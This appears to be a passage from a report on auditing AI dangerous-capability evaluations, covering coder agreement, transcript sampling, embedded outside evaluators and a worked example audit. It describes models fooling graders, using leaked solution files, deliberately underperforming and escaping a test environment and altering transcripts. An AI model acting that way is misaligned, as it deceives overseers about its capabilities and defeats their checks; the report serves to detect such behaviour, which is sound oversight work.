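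Kappa is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Suppose each coder marks 90 per cent of documents "absent". If they assigned their marks at random, they would still agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 85 per cent of the time, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17. Angulo and colleagues used a version that gives partial credit for near misses. Their median kappa across the eight items was 0.21, about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. One coder later recoded a few documents, and the kappa between the old and new codes was 0.84.

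Some of the low kappa values arise because nearly every document left the item out. For derivative contamination, for example, the coders agreed 79 per cent of the time, but kappa was still zero. The coders really did disagree about subgroups and acquired contamination. After the researchers clarified the instructions, 18 disagreements about acquired contamination remained, and ten of them were over whether the item applied at all.

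The percentages are therefore rough, but the general lack of disclosure is clear. An auditor who scores developers' reports should have a second person score them separately and should publish the disagreements. Developers may find the form easier to fill in than the coders did, because they don't have to infer their own methods from a document, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Why a completed form can mislead

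Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nobody can verify a model info sheet without the code and data, and that a wrong answer on it may falsely reassure reviewers. They still think the sheet helps, because a specific false statement is easier to challenge than an omission. Angulo and colleagues similarly concede that their own form makes a missing claim easy to notice but can't prevent a false one.

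Scientists can reduce this problem by publishing their materials, as the civil war researchers did. Developers often can't, because the next model may train on published test questions and some of the biology material could help an attacker. An honest mistake on the form may then go unnoticed for years.

Angulo and colleagues' own example shows how easily this happens. Their sample form for a genetics test marks acquired contamination as "controlled" because the network was off and somebody had reviewed the transcripts. But nobody had monitored whether the model broke out of its test environment. Their checking software flags the entry, which should be "unknown" under their rules.

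### Audits that inspect the work

An auditor who suspects training contamination or tuning can rerun the test on new questions. This is easiest if the evaluator has published a procedure for generating them. Otherwise, it takes a lot of work to find comparable questions. Yang and colleagues matched tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with similar bug fixes from the same projects outside the benchmark. Each model read a description of the bug and named up to three files that might need changing.

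They started with 199 pairs but kept only 100, mostly because a description in one half of the pair gave away the answer. GPT-4.1 found the right file for 71 per cent of the benchmark tasks and 61 per cent of the comparison tasks. The interval for the difference ran from −3 to 23 points, so the result was inconclusive. Judging by the width of that interval, they would have needed about 350 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The comparison tasks were also public, so the models may have trained on them too, which would make the difference smaller.

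Auditors' tools need testing as much as developers' tools do. Yang and colleagues also tried to measure whether the models could reproduce the published fixes. They first checked their scoring program against human judgement, but couldn't establish that it caught enough real cases, so they drew no conclusion.

Transcript review is better for finding cases where the model looked up answers or fooled the grader. It can also reveal refusals, broken tools and attempts that ran out of computing budget, all of which make a model look less capable. For the AI-assisted review described earlier, CAISI gave its reviewer models examples of what did and didn't count as each kind of cheating, and an "other" category for new kinds. Each reviewer model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and listed the relevant messages, and CAISI reported cases where the average confidence was at least 5. Because the relevant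 messages are listed, a person can check a flagged case quickly.

Transcripts may be incomplete if a model escapes from its test environment. Angulo and colleagues note that investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face found altered transcripts. OpenAI first said that the intrusion had reached an answer key, but the independent investigators concluded that the target was the scoring system. Evaluators should log network connections and file changes on a separate machine that the model can't reach, so that an auditor can compare these logs with the transcripts.

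For an uplift trial, the most useful evidence is the raw data, with names removed, and a dated copy of the analysis plan. An auditor can then include the dropouts, calculate the outcome specified in the plan and check whether the result depends on one or two people. This need not take long for a small trial, such as Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which had at most 20 participants.

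An outside body can also write the test and keep the questions. The prediction contests described earlier avoid much leakage this way. Kapoor and Narayanan add that contest organisers have no stake in who wins, but warn that competitors may concentrate on one score and neglect everything else that matters.

This solution needs two changes for dangerous capability evaluations. A commercial model usually runs on the developer's computers, so the developer receives the questions as soon as the outside body uses them. The outside body would need either an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them, or a secure copy of the model that the outside body can run. It also has to do its own elicitation, because a developer, unlike a competitor, may prefer a low score.

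### How many transcripts to read

If a share f of runs is affected by some problem and an auditor reads n transcripts chosen at random, her chance of seeing at least one affected run is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 3 per cent of runs are affected, a random sample of 50 transcripts has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one affected run, and a sample of 99 has a 95 per cent chance. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts and finds none affected can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 3 per cent of runs are affected. This upper limit is approximately 3 / n, where n is the number of transcripts read.

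These figures assume that she recognises every case. If she recognises only half, reading 50 transcripts gives her a 53 per cent chance of noticing at least one, and finding nothing in 100 leaves an upper limit of about 6 per cent. She can measure her accuracy by having a colleague mix known cases into the pile.

They also assume that the runs are independent. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each run many times, and the model always uses a loophole in three of them. An auditor who reads one transcript from each of 50 tasks has an 88 per cent chance of seeing the loophole. If the auditor instead reads ten transcripts from each of five tasks, the chance falls to 14 per cent, although the total is still 50 transcripts.

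An auditor is more likely to find errors if she samples from the runs where they would occur. Suppose a model passes 120 of 1,000 runs and cheated in 30 of those passes. Reading ten transcripts from the whole set gives her about a 26 per cent chance of finding a cheat, while reading ten from the passes gives her about a 94 per cent chance. To find errors that make a model look less capable than it is, she should sample the failures instead. Each sample supports a conclusion only about the group it came from.

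AI reviewers can read every run, but people still have to check their work. In the same 1,000 runs, a reviewer model that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean runs would flag about 76. Only 27 of those would be cheating, but a person could check all 76 far faster than all 1,000. The 924 unflagged runs would still include three cheats. Someone who read 100 of those runs at random would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding any of the three.

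### What outsiders could see in late 2026

Most of these audits need material that only the developer has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team of six from METR, who have company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. Outside evaluators can instead examine this information and publish their reasoning.

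A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the rules on publication. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

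METR worked under broader restrictions in its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the study with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. In METR's accompanying review of the August risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

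The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On November 27, a House of Commons committee requested the full report. On December 4, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, for the same commercial reasons as McCandlish. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11, since commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish something but doesn't prevent a committee from reading it in private.

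OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 16) names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot seems much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

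Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and review selected alignment evaluations and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people at OpenAI for four months and a right to explain publicly how the conditions limited their work.

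Transluce and Apollo Research are studying whether models deceive people or undermine oversight, so a developer couldn't cite these two pilots as a check on its biology or hacking tests. An auditor should also ask who chooses the transcripts, because the sampling calculations above hold only if the assessors draw transcripts at random from a complete list.

Giving outsiders access also doesn't determine what they should check. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluators have no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report, and no settled source of funding. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could prove false. In her view, the field can't develop standards if it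 has to rely on judgements based on evidence nobody else can see.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that developers should state their safety claims and outsiders should try to verify or falsify each one and report publicly. That would address vague claims but not secret evidence. A second team could examine the same confidential data without seeing the first team's conclusions, which would show whether the judgement depends on who makes it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

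### Matching audits to errors

The likelihoods in this table are judgements about a typical evaluation in 2026, not measured rates. The evidence for some of them is thin.

| Error | Likelihood | Evidence | Effect on how dangerous the model looks | Cheapest audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget too small | High | All ten models in a UK government study of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens | Less | Rerun a random sample of tasks with ten times the budget |
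| Old results applied to new models | High | Four leading models came out during Active Site's trial | Less | Compare the dates |
| Too few participants | High | Active Site's trial was larger than most but had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds | Less, if the developer reads "not significant" as "no effect" | Recalculate the interval |
| Questions drawn from published papers | High | Angulo and colleagues consider this endemic in expert fields | More | Ask for the source of each question |
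| Test questions in the training data | Medium | Anthropic regarded some leakage as inevitable | More | Have the developer search the data |
| Found answers and fooled graders | Medium, but varies greatly | From about 0.1% to 15% of runs in different studies | More, if those runs count as passes | Read a sample of passes |
| Tuning on the scored tasks | Medium | Little direct evidence; 48 of 71 papers in one medical review made the equivalent mistake | More | Ask for a dated log of set-ups and scores |
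| Control participants using AI | Medium and rising | 4 of 76 admitted it in Active Site's trial, despite technical blocks | Less | Compare network logs with an exit survey |
| Experts supplying the key ideas | Medium | In RAND's study, the best plan's biology came from the team's own reading | More | Have a second expert mark who contributed what |
| Cut-off chosen after the results | Low to medium | Developers do revise thresholds, but there is no direct evidence that results prompted the changes | Either | Compare dated versions of the plan and policy |
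| Deliberate underperformance | Unknown | Models can often recognise tests, which doesn't show that they hide abilities | Less | Train the model briefly on similar tasks and retest; not cheap |

An audit is worth the effort only if it could change the conclusion, so the most likely error isn't always the one to check first. If a model scored below a warning line, the auditor should start with the rows marked "less", two of which require only comparing dates or doing arithmetic. If it scored above the line, she should start with the rows marked "more".

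She should still check for at least one error in the opposite direction, so that her corrections don't bias the score themselves.

### An invented evaluation with three flaws

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and sets a warning line at 50 per cent before seeing the results. The model solves 42 tasks. The developer reports that the model is below the line and therefore needs no extra safeguards. On a disclosure form, the developer records solution contamination as "controlled" because the test machines had no internet access, and leaves the elicitation budget blank.

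The auditor finds the first flaw using only the published report. If the tasks are a sample of the kind of hacking the developer is worried about, a score of 42 out of 100 gives a 95 per cent interval of 33 to 52 per cent. This interval includes the developer's threshold, so the developer hasn't ruled out that the model has reached it.

Next, she asks for the transcripts and reads 15 of the 42 passes. In three of them, the model opened a solution file that somebody had left on the test machine. She reads the other passes and finds eight such cases in all. (A sample of 15 had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of the eight.) The developer had written "controlled" in good faith, but had thought only about the internet. Ten machines had contained solution files, including two on which the model had failed its task. The developer deletes the files and repeats all ten tasks. The model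 solves three, and the score drops to 37 per cent.

If the auditor stopped here, she would make the developer's conclusion look stronger, because the new interval lies entirely below the line. But she also reads 15 failures, and in six of them the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens. The developer repeats all 100 tasks, not only the failures, with ten times the token budget and no solution files, and the model solves 56.

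| Stage | Score | 95 per cent interval | Below the 50 per cent line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As reported | 42% | 33% to 52% | Not established |
| Without solution files | 37% | 28% to 47% | Apparently |
| With a larger budget as well | 56% | 46% to 65% | Not established |

The auditor can now replace the developer's claim with a narrower one: "With no solution files and the larger token budget, the model solved 56 of 100 tasks, so we cannot rule out that it has reached the warning line." If the developer's policy requires safeguards in that situation, the developer should add them now. The next audit to request is a search of the training data. It would have been a waste of money at the start, but the score is now above the line, and training contamination could explain that.
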